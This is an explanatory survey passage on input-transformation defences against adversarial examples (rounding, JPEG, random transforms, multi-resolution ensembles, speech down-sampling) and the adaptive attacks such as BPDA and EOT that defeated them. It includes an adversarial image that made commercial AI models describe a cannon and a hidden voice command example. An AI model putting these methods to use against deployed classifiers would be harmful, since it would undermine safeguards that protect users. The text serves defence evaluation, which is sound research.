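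The attacker has to keep the real rounding in step 1. If they used the identity there too, moving the pixel from 0.30 to 0.35 would look like progress even though the defended model's input had not changed. Athalye and colleagues found that using a substitute in both the forward and backward passes either failed or was many times less effective. Even with the real rounding, each iteration is only approximately right, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack on an undefended model.

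Thermometer encoding turns one number into several, so the identity function can't replace it on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced the jump at level k of l with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), on that pass. For a pixel of 0.66 and the third of ten levels, the ramp gives 0.36, and this value rises steadily as the pixel gets brighter.

### What was left of the defences

| Defence | Data | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy under the new attack |
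|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, strength 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding alone was no better than having no defence. Even at half the budget, 0.015, accuracy was only 1%. Combining it with adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. The encoded network had learned to resist the designers' own attack, which was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

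The ImageNet test used 1,000 images, each with a random wrong label as the target, and the attack produced the target label every time. BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG. The attack needed EOT against cropping, because the crops are chosen at random, and both methods against variance minimisation and quilting. Blocking gradients and adding randomness therefore didn't stop the attack, although Athalye and colleagues note that quilting might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

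Their paper gives two sizes for this last budget. The text equates a strength of 0.01 with a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, but a summary table lists 0.005. The smaller figure is probably right, because pixel values in a typical photograph have a root mean square near 0.5, and 1% of that is 0.005, a little over one level on the 0–255 scale.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

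### Signs of misleading gradients

A defence can disrupt gradients without its designers noticing. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which should be stronger.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures. With no limit, it could turn any picture into a different one.
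- Random guessing finds adversarial examples within the budget where the gradient attack finds none. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random changes.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own tests, where an attacker with less information did more damage. The adversarially trained network stayed 80% accurate when they attacked it directly, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence can show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients.

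### A smooth version of JPEG

JPEG's only gradient-blocking step is the rounding of its coefficients, since its other lossy step, reducing the resolution of the colour layers, is simple averaging. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, therefore built a version of JPEG with a different rounding function. If r is the nearest whole number to a coefficient c that JPEG has already divided by its step size, their version returns

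r + (c − r)³

For c = 1.6 this gives 2 − 0.064 = 1.936, close to the true answer of 2. The error is never more than 0.125. The slope is 3(c − r)², which is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The attack therefore gives the most weight to coefficients near a rounding boundary, which a small change can push across, whereas the identity weights all coefficients equally.

Shin and Song used the smooth version to design their attacks and tested them against ordinary JPEG compression. They tried to make ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 7/255. The table shows how often they succeeded.

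| Attack designed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Tests against static attackers can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the first row, JPEG compression at quality 25 stopped 999 in 1,000 attacks that did not account for it, but an attacker who planned for compression succeeded on more than two-thirds of the same pictures.

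The second row shows that an attack tuned to one quality setting transfers badly to others. Keeping the setting secret or changing it from time to time, as proposed with the earlier JPEG voting scheme, might therefore help against such an attack. It gives little protection against the attack in the last row, at least for settings within the range the attacker planned for. That attack even beat the specialised one at quality 25.

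Attackers still use both kinds of substitute. *MetaCloak-JPEG*, the 2026 system that alters portraits to protect them from deepfakes, rounds normally in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. The 2018 attack was very similar, though the paper describes this use of the method as novel. When rounding is treated as the identity, the whole JPEG process is also close to the identity, apart from the lower colour resolution.

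### Measuring robustness without an attack

A successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but not how close the nearest adversarial example is. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated that distance for pictures with and without rounding and JPEG compression.

CLEVER measures the gap between the model's raw scores for its chosen label and another label, then estimates the fastest rate at which any nearby change to the picture could shrink that gap. If the gap is 6 and can shrink by at most 20 per unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than 6/20 = 0.3 can close it. Nobody can check every nearby picture, so CLEVER samples gradients at random points and uses statistics to estimate the largest, which means the resulting score is not a guarantee.

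Rounding would make a naive version of this measurement useless, because every sampled gradient would be zero. The lead would then seem impossible to reduce, and the score would rise to the highest value the method allows. Weng and colleagues therefore used BPDA to get meaningful gradients. They tested 3-bit copies and JPEG at quality 75 on a sample of 100 ImageNet pictures, leaving out those the network misclassified.

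| Target label | No transformation | 3-bit | JPEG 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the model more robust, because they do not noticeably increase the scores. All six scores fell, by 19% to 28%, possibly because the network was not trained on such copies and started with a smaller lead on them. Their 3-bit copies also set the lower bits to zero, which makes a picture slightly darker as well as coarser.

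### Feature distillation: a JPEG table for networks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) still saw promise in compression. In *Feature Distillation*, they argued that JPEG's weakness as a defence lies in its table of step sizes, which its designers chose for human eyes. They found that the changes made by one-step attacks were spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies, so ordinary JPEG, which uses finer steps for low frequencies, leaves many of them intact. In their test, JPEG at quality 50 still let 62% of attacks through and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 8%.

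They designed a new table in two stages. The first uses the fact that if an attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, no coefficient in an 8 × 8 block can change by more than 8ε. With a step size above 16ε, any such change is less than half a step, so by itself it rounds to zero.

Whether rounding removes the attacker's change also depends on the picture's own coefficients. With an attack budget of 2 levels and a step size of 40, a coefficient of 58 rounds to 40, but if the attacker adds 3, it becomes 61 and rounds to 80. To solve this, Liu and colleagues compress the picture twice, once in the camera and once just before classification. The camera stores the coefficient as 40, so if the attacker then adds 3, the second compression rounds 43 back to 40.

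If every step were that coarse, the second compression would remove almost any change an attacker could make within the budget, but ordinary pictures would lose too much detail. The second stage therefore gives smaller steps to the frequencies whose coefficients vary most in ordinary pictures, on the reasoning that the network relies on them most. An adaptive attacker probably gets through at those frequencies. The scheme also assumes that the attacker acts between the two compressions, so it doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which would already be in the scene when the camera compressed it.

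Liu and colleagues report about 90% accuracy against several standard attacks, with a loss of no more than 1% on ordinary pictures. Accuracy against BPDA was about 60%. They called this the best result for a defence of its kind, but acknowledged that the method is not completely immune.

### The 2020 comparison

In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) independently tested six earlier defences: feature distillation, SHIELD, plain JPEG, bit-depth reduction, variance minimisation and pixel deflection, which moves a few pixels around at random and then smooths the picture. They rebuilt each defence and attacked it with BPDA on 100 ImageNet pictures that the undefended classifier labelled correctly, aiming for a random wrong label each time.

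After 50 rounds, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against five of the six defences, and accuracy with those five was below 5%. The sixth, feature distillation, kept the attack's success rate below 20%.

Feature distillation's accuracy, however, was only about 40%. An attack that aims for a particular wrong label counts as a failure if the model gives a different wrong label, and that must have happened for at least about 40% of the pictures. When Qiu and colleagues let the attack use its full budget, feature distillation's accuracy fell to 10%. They describe it as better than the other defences but still not very effective.

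Qiu and colleagues set a generous full budget, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, citing Athalye and colleagues. If the 0.05 in the 2018 paper was a slip for 0.005, the attacker in the 2020 test could make changes ten times as large as those in the 2018 test.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each defence changes a picture. BPDA with the identity relies on the copy being close to the original, and feature distillation makes a much cruder copy than the others. The table shows the L2 change for an ordinary picture and the remaining accuracy on such pictures.

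| Defence | L2 change | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distillation | 0.134 | 97% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.071 | 92% |
| SHIELD | 0.041 | 94% |
| Variance minimisation | 0.034 | 95% |
| Pixel deflection | 0.015 | 97% |

The figures fit that explanation, and it is impressive that the crudest copy reduces accuracy the least. But they show only that the identity function is a poor substitute for feature distillation. A better substitute, perhaps one like Shin and Song's smooth rounding, might make the attack more effective.

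Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by randomly stretching and squeezing parts of the picture. When they applied feature distillation and then this random distortion, accuracy stayed at 58% under a full-budget attack combining BPDA and EOT, which succeeded 7% of the time.

They then broke the defence themselves with a simpler attack. They ignored the compression, attacked only the random distortion, and tested candidates until one happened to fool the whole system. This succeeded on half the pictures within 59 rounds and on 90% within 7,424. They consider the attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took nearly 20 hours, but at that pace the first 59 would take about seven minutes. Athalye and colleagues had also already argued against crediting a defence for making attackers wait. Applying feature distillation three times in a row slowed the attack much more, and its success rate was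 still below 50% after 10,000 rounds.

### Attacks that need no gradient from the defence

Even a defence that blocked gradients perfectly wouldn't stop every attacker. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including feature distillation, against attackers who never look inside the model. The attacker sends training pictures to the defended system, records its answers, and trains a separate network to imitate them. Nothing blocks this second network's gradients, so the attacker can use them to make adversarial examples, which may also fool the original system.

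On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% over having no defence. That count doesn't show how well feature distillation did individually, but it does show why Mahmood and colleagues want both kinds of test. In most areas of security, a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. A defence that works by spoiling gradients can be an exception, because the attacker with less knowledge doesn't use them.

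### Old defences as baselines in 2026

Rounding to 3 bits and JPEG at quality 75 are still used as baselines. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared them with a filter that imitates connections between light-sensitive cells in the eye. They trained three kinds of network on grey CIFAR-10 pictures passed through the filter, and trained others in the same way on rounded or compressed pictures.

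| Preprocessing | One-step attack, 0.015 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit or JPEG 75 | About 20% | About 10% |
| Retina filter | 56–71% | 44–68% |
| Retina filter, trained with noise | 70–79% | 69–85% |

The baselines did badly even though Yue and colleagues made the adversarial examples by attacking each trained network without its filter, and applied the filter only afterwards. This setup resembles the third setting in the 2017 tests, where rounding and JPEG were also weak.

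When trained with noise, two of the three networks behind the retina filter were more accurate under PGD than under the one-step attack, even though PGD had twice the budget. That result is on the 2018 list of reasons to suspect the gradients. Here it may only mean that the one-step changes survived the unexpected filter better, as they often do.

To check the gradients, Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network that gradients can pass through and repeated the attacks, which this time succeeded. They conclude that the filter probably works by hiding the true gradient, and that its benefit disappears when the attacker can get past it. They add that a living eye might keep this protection because the brain sends no signals back to the retina. An attacker with a copy of the software can still pass gradients back through the filter by rewriting it in the same way.

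## Random transformations and several resolutions at once

An attacker who can run the defender's rounding or compression can search for a change that survives it. Some defenders have tried to prevent this by choosing the transformation at random for each picture, so nobody knows in advance which copy the model will receive. SHIELD randomized the JPEG quality, and Xu and colleagues randomized the rounding cut-offs in feature squeezing. Others give the model several resolutions of a picture together, so the same change has to work at all of them.

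### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put a random step in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It resizes a 299 × 299 picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest of the frame with zeros. A picture r pixels across fits in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible copies is

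Σ (332 − r)² = 12,528

where r runs from 299 to 330. The copies lose very little detail, because the picture never shrinks. Instead, the defence shifts the attacker's pattern out of line with the pixels that the attacker designed it for.

A tiny change in image size can undo most of an attack's effect. In one test, resizing pictures from 330 to 331 pixels wide raised accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%.

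The defence needs no retraining and only slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. On 5,000 pictures that every network in the test had labelled correctly, accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%. Xie and colleagues then tried three attackers, one that didn't know about the random step, one that attacked a single fixed copy, and one that attacked 21 fixed copies together. The table shows the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network.

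| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One fixed copy | 21 fixed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, size 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The attacker gained almost nothing by planning for one copy, but a good deal by planning for 21. Xie and colleagues described an attack on all 12,528 copies as "computationally impossible". They combined the random step with an adversarially trained network and came second of 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, with a score of 0.924. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773.

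### Averaging over the random draws

The attacker doesn't need to try every copy. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for a picture that works on average over the defender's random choices. Let t be a transformation drawn from the defender's distribution T, and let f be whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the probability of a chosen wrong label. EOT maximises the average of f(t(x)) over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

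∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

where E is the average over T and the sum runs over k random draws. At each step, the attacker draws k new transformations, calculates the gradient through each one, averages the results and moves the picture in that direction within the budget. If a transformation also blocks gradients, as JPEG does, the attacker adds BPDA.

Averaging helps because the gradient from a single draw mixes a direction that works for most copies with one that works only for that copy. Suppose brightening a certain pixel helps the attacker by 1 unit on average, but single draws follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 4. A single draw then gives the wrong direction about 40% of the time, compared with about 21% for an average of 10 draws and less than 1% for an average of 100.

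The attacker can also use just a few draws per step, because errors partly cancel over many steps. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws gave useful gradients against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Athalye and colleagues also explained that the attack on 21 copies had fallen short because it overfitted to those copies and worked less well on others. EOT, which used new draws at each step, reduced the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%. It produced its chosen label for every picture, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the network got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. Their budget of 0.031 was also smaller than the 10/255 (about 0.039) used in the attack that left accuracy at 32.8%.

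Randomness can even help an attacker who gets several tries. If an altered picture fools the model on 20% of draws, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one success.

### BaRT: up to ten transformations in a row

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, accepted that any single transformation would fail and tested whether combining many weak ones would make a strong defence. Their defence, BaRT, applies several random transformations in random order and with random settings. An attacker then needs one change that still works under a huge number of combinations.

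NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* describes a pool of 25 transformations, including added noise and reduced colour precision. The researchers could defeat each transformation every time when it was used alone. They then applied up to ten at once and attacked the defence with EOT and BPDA. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
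|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65 | 36 |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78 | 1.5 |

Raff and colleagues report up to a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, from 1.5% accuracy on attacked pictures to 36%. The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier accuracy was close to zero. BaRT still got nearly two-thirds of the attacked pictures wrong, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 11 percentage points.

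With ten transformations, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label never succeeded. NVIDIA also counts the computing time an attacker needs in BaRT's favour, because the full set of attacks took almost a year on one of the company's DGX machines. However, an attack can be slow because the attacker's gradients are poor as well as because the defence is strong.

### Poor substitutes for the transformations

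*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that BaRT's evaluation had used poor gradients. To apply BPDA, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and passed gradients through that network. They did this even for transformations smooth enough to have exact gradients.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The attacks in the table all use EOT and differ only in the source of their gradients. The full version has 26 transformations, and the smooth version has the 21 of these with exact gradients.

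| Gradients used | Full BaRT | Smooth transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained imitations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Treating every transformation as if it did nothing worked better than imitating it with a trained network. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, while cropping a 224 × 224 picture can move a pixel much further. The imitations were also trained on untouched pictures, but during an attack most of them receive pictures that other transformations have already changed. And when a gradient passes through several transformations, one bad imitation can make it inaccurate.

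The last row also shows that removing all the transformations without useful gradients, including rounding and JPEG, left accuracy under the best attack almost unchanged. At least in this test, they added no measurable protection to the smooth transformations.

### A better attack on a better defence

BaRT's designers had not explained their choice of settings, so its weakness might have come from bad tuning. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built the strongest version they could. They used a pool of 33 transformations and replaced the gradient-blocking ones with smooth versions, including Shin and Song's version of JPEG. They then used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each transformation. The defended model averages its predictions over several transformed copies of the input.

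They then improved the attack in three ways:

- Ordinary EOT calculates the network's error on each copy and averages the errors. The new attack averages the raw label scores first, then increases the lead of the best wrong label over the right one.
- It reduces the gradient that passes through some of the network's blocks, in favour of the shortcuts around them. Earlier work had found that this helps an attack transfer between networks, and a network behaves a little differently with each random draw.
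- It combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, using several rates of decay at once.

The change to the averaging matters partly because cross-entropy, the usual error measure, gives almost no gradient for a copy that the network labels correctly with high confidence. Copies that already fool the network therefore dominate the average, although the attacker most needs to know how to change the copies that don't yet fool it.

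The table compares attacks on the tuned defence. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks for comparing defences, and here it also uses EOT. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

A tester who used only ordinary EOT on Imagenette would have concluded that the defence kept most of its accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much the gradients varied from draw to draw and found that the attacks with the steadiest gradients were the most effective. So random transformations can protect a model from EOT too if the gradients are noisy enough, but only until someone finds a better way to average them.

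AutoAttack did worst, although it has a mode for randomised models. That mode left accuracy at 88.62%, almost the same as with no attack. This is partly because AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture after the first wrong answer, and a randomised model may well classify the same picture correctly on the next random draw.

### Adding adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defended model on adversarial examples from their new attack. The table includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against robustness.

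| Model | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.41% | 0% | 95.10% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations, adversarially trained | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training only | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES only | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

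The paper's abstract calls the gain from this training large, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for Imagenette. The new attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, but only 50 were practical during training, so the model learned from weak examples.

On CIFAR-10, a network defended only by random transformations kept almost 30% accuracy under attack, while an undefended network kept none. Some of that may be real robustness, though an even better attack could lower it. But the two models without randomness were more robust and about as accurate on ordinary pictures. They are also much easier to test, because their gradients don't change from one run to the next.

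### A stack of four resolutions

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network each picture at four resolutions at once. They shrank a 32 × 32 CIFAR picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4, enlarged the copies to the original size and stacked them with the full picture. A colour picture has three channels (red, green and blue), so the stack has twelve. Each copy also got random noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. The researchers took the idea from human eyes, which make constant tiny movements and see less detail away from the centre of view.

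Using several resolutions at once should work without hiding any gradients, because random fine noise mostly cancels out when an image is shrunk. Each pixel in the 4 × 4 copy stands for 64 pixels of the original. Suppose shrinking averages them and the attacker can change each one by up to 8/255. If the attacker moves each of the 64 pixels up or down by that amount at random, the coarse pixel typically moves by only about 1/255. The attacker has to push all 64 the same way to move it by the full 8/255. An attack that works at every resolution therefore needs broad patches of light and colour as well as fine noise, and a person is more likely to see something recognisable in broad patches.

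Their attacks on the model produced recognisable images. When they started from a plain grey square and increased the model's score for "apple", they got a picture of an apple, whereas an ordinary network gives noise. They take this as support for their hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it make sense to people.

The same paper shows that one change can work across resolutions if the budget is larger. Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a photograph of a sea turtle with a sum of patterns at many resolutions, chosen to match the words "a cannon". With a budget of 20/255, four commercial AI models of the time still described a turtle. At 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described a cannon, and only Gemini Advanced still described a turtle.

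### The vote across layers

The defence also uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the activity in each layer and found that an attack on the network's final answer barely affects most of these classifiers. If an attack makes the network label a picture of a dog as a car, the classifiers on earlier layers still mostly answer "dog". A vote among the layers could therefore recover the right answer, as long as one layer that is badly wrong can't outweigh the rest.

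Their voting rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that label.
3. For each label, take the median across the layers. The label with the highest median wins.

In this made-up example, an attack has fooled only layer C:

| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
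| Layer A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer B | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Layer C | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Plain average | 4.3 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The plain average gives "car" because of a single score of 20. Under CrossMax, step 1 turns that 20 into 0 and layer C's score for "dog" into −18, and the median then ignores both. (For layers of one network, which differ in quality, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a high-ranking score such as the third highest in place of the median.)

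The rule also makes gradients harder for an attacker to follow. In the example, the final score for "car" comes from layer B. If the attacker raises layer B's score far enough, another layer's score becomes the median and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect.

### The claimed accuracies

They tested the defence against perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack's mode for randomised models. The full version combines three separately trained networks, and each network's output is a vote across its layers. The last row gives the best earlier results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

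| Version | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| With the vote across layers | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Three, with light adversarial training | 78.13% | 51.28% |
| Best earlier result | 73.71% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 pictures, so 71.88% could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. The paper also lists lower accuracies from the attack runs themselves, including 21.88% on CIFAR-10 for the four resolutions alone after the second attack in the suite. The higher figures probably come from showing the finished pictures to the model again with new random noise. If the higher figures had held up, the defence would have matched the results of years of work on adversarial training without using any, and a little adversarial training would have put it well ahead.

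The choice of test is a bigger problem. Two years earlier, the random-transformation defence had kept 88.62% accuracy on Imagenette against the same mode of AutoAttack, but a better attack could reduce that to 6.34%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan did look for hidden gradients. In a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, they replaced the ranked score in step 3 with a plain average, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argue that it would have fallen much further if the ranking had been accidentally hiding the gradients. However, the averaged version still had the random noise, so this check couldn't reveal masking caused by the noise.

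### The re-evaluation and the reply

Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and the voting rule do hide the gradients. They used standard methods for adaptive attacks to bring the defence's accuracy close to zero. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a mistake in Zhang and colleagues' code that accounted for part of that result.

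The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's picture instead of the original. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found that the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough noise to obscure the original picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error within days.

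They corrected it in early 2025, but the attack kept most of its effect, reducing accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Fort objects that they attacked a simple demonstration model. He reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a larger network. That is better than 14%, but less than half the 48% originally claimed and well below the 42.67% that adversarial training had already reached.

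Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw attacked pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. If a change alters what people see, the model hasn't really made a mistake. This is a fair point and fits the idea that attacks across several resolutions need broad, visible patches. But two tiny pictures with a short list of answers can't show how often this happens, and a fair comparison would also have to exclude such attacks on adversarially trained models.

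### What was left without the noisy gradients

Random resizing and padding added no robustness against attacks that used EOT. Random transformations kept some accuracy against the best attack, most clearly on CIFAR-10, but less than adversarial training did without any randomness. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness arose because the first testers averaged the gradients poorly.

It is less clear whether using several resolutions helps. Down-sampling lets gradients through, so any robustness it adds should survive a better attack. The re-evaluated defence did keep an accuracy of 11% to 14%, but it combined the resolutions with random noise and a vote across layers, and any of the three could explain that result. A cleaner test would be to train a network on the four resolutions without the noise or the vote, and attack it with exact gradients.

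## Down-sampling and quantisation of speech recordings

A digital recording is a list of numbers, like a digital picture, so most ways of making a picture coarser also work on sound. Each number, or sample, describes the sound wave at one instant. Speech recognisers often take 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767 (16 bits). There are three main ways to make a reduced-fidelity copy:

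- Down-sampling keeps fewer samples per second. A recording can only carry frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so going from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000 removes everything above 3,000 Hz.
- Quantisation rounds each sample to one of fewer values, as bit-depth reduction does with pixels. At 6 bits there are 64 values, about 1,024 apart on the 16-bit scale.
- Rebuilding keeps only a compact summary of the sound and generates a new recording from it.

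### Commands that people can't make out

An attacker has two ways to make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence that a listener doesn't hear. One is to garble a spoken command until only the machine can recognise it. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) extracted the acoustic features that recognisers use and turned them back into sound with added noise, which removes many of the cues that people rely on. They adjusted the settings by trial and error. Phones recognised the garbled version of "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials, but only 22% of the people who heard it understood it. The attack worked less well with "Call 911", which phones recognised 40% of the time and people 94%.

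An attacker can also add faint noise to an ordinary recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as a different sentence. The altered recording is called an adversarial example. A typical neural recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and gives each letter a probability in each frame. The attacker picks a target sentence and uses gradients to find a small change to the recording that makes the target's letters likely in the right order. A person still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a slight hiss.

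Carlini and colleagues tested a rough kind of down-sampling against their garbled commands. It keeps a random share of the samples and throws away the rest. They sent 27,589 garbled sentences and 16,440 normal ones to Google's speech recogniser:

| Samples kept | Garbled sentences transcribed correctly | Accuracy lost on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.74% | – |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
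| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

The recogniser can only just make out garbled commands, so a small loss of quality makes many of them unrecognisable. Normal speech can lose more quality and still be recognised. The results don't support Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that such filters can effectively eliminate hidden commands with little effect on normal speech. At the 92% setting, which they prefer, nearly two-thirds of the commands that had worked still worked. At 80%, they call the effect on normal speech probably unacceptable.

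They did not test an adaptive attacker, who could, for example, start from slightly clearer commands. They acknowledge that someone might build commands to withstand the filter, though the random choice of samples makes this harder.

### WaveGuard and the character error rate

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used the copy for a comparison instead. Their detector transcribes the recording x and an altered copy g(x), then measures how far apart the two transcripts are. The disagreement score is the character error rate:

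CER = (fewest edits that turn one transcript into the other) / (length of the longer transcript)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and spaces count as characters. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the recording.

In one example, a person says "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about", but an attacker has added noise that makes the recogniser return "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the transcript is "srown to withe cot gom".

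| Original | Copy | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| browse | srown | 3 (replace b and s, remove e) |
| to | to | 0 |
| evil | withe | 5 (replace all four letters, add one) |
| dot | cot | 1 |
| com | gom | 1 |

That makes 10 edits. Both transcripts have 22 characters, so the score is 10/22, or about 0.45. Without the attack, the transcripts of the recording and the filtered copy are identical, so the score is 0. The filtered copy's transcript is nonsense, but it still exposes the attack. With the quantised copy, the recogniser gets the true sentence almost completely right.

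### Comparing sentences instead of probabilities

Feature squeezing compares two lists of probabilities for the same labels in the same order, so it can subtract them entry by entry. Two transcripts may have different lengths. An extra letter near the start of one shifts every later letter, so a position-by-position comparison would count nearly all of them as wrong. Edit distance avoids this by finding the best alignment first.

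The character error rate also doesn't reflect the recogniser's confidence. If the copy greatly lowers that confidence for every word but the text stays the same, the score is still 0, whereas a probability score would rise. The error rate also measures differences in spelling rather than meaning. "Unlock the door" and "lock the door" are opposite commands, but they differ by 2 edits in 15 characters, a score of only 0.13.

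Getting the same chosen sentence from two recordings should be harder for an attacker than getting the same wrong label for two pictures. To fool WaveGuard with a chosen command, the attacker must make both the original recording and its reduced-fidelity copy produce every letter of the command, and in the recognisers that Hussain and colleagues describe, the prediction for each frame also depends on other frames. They give this as the reason defences that fail on images might do better on speech.

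### Detection of static attacks

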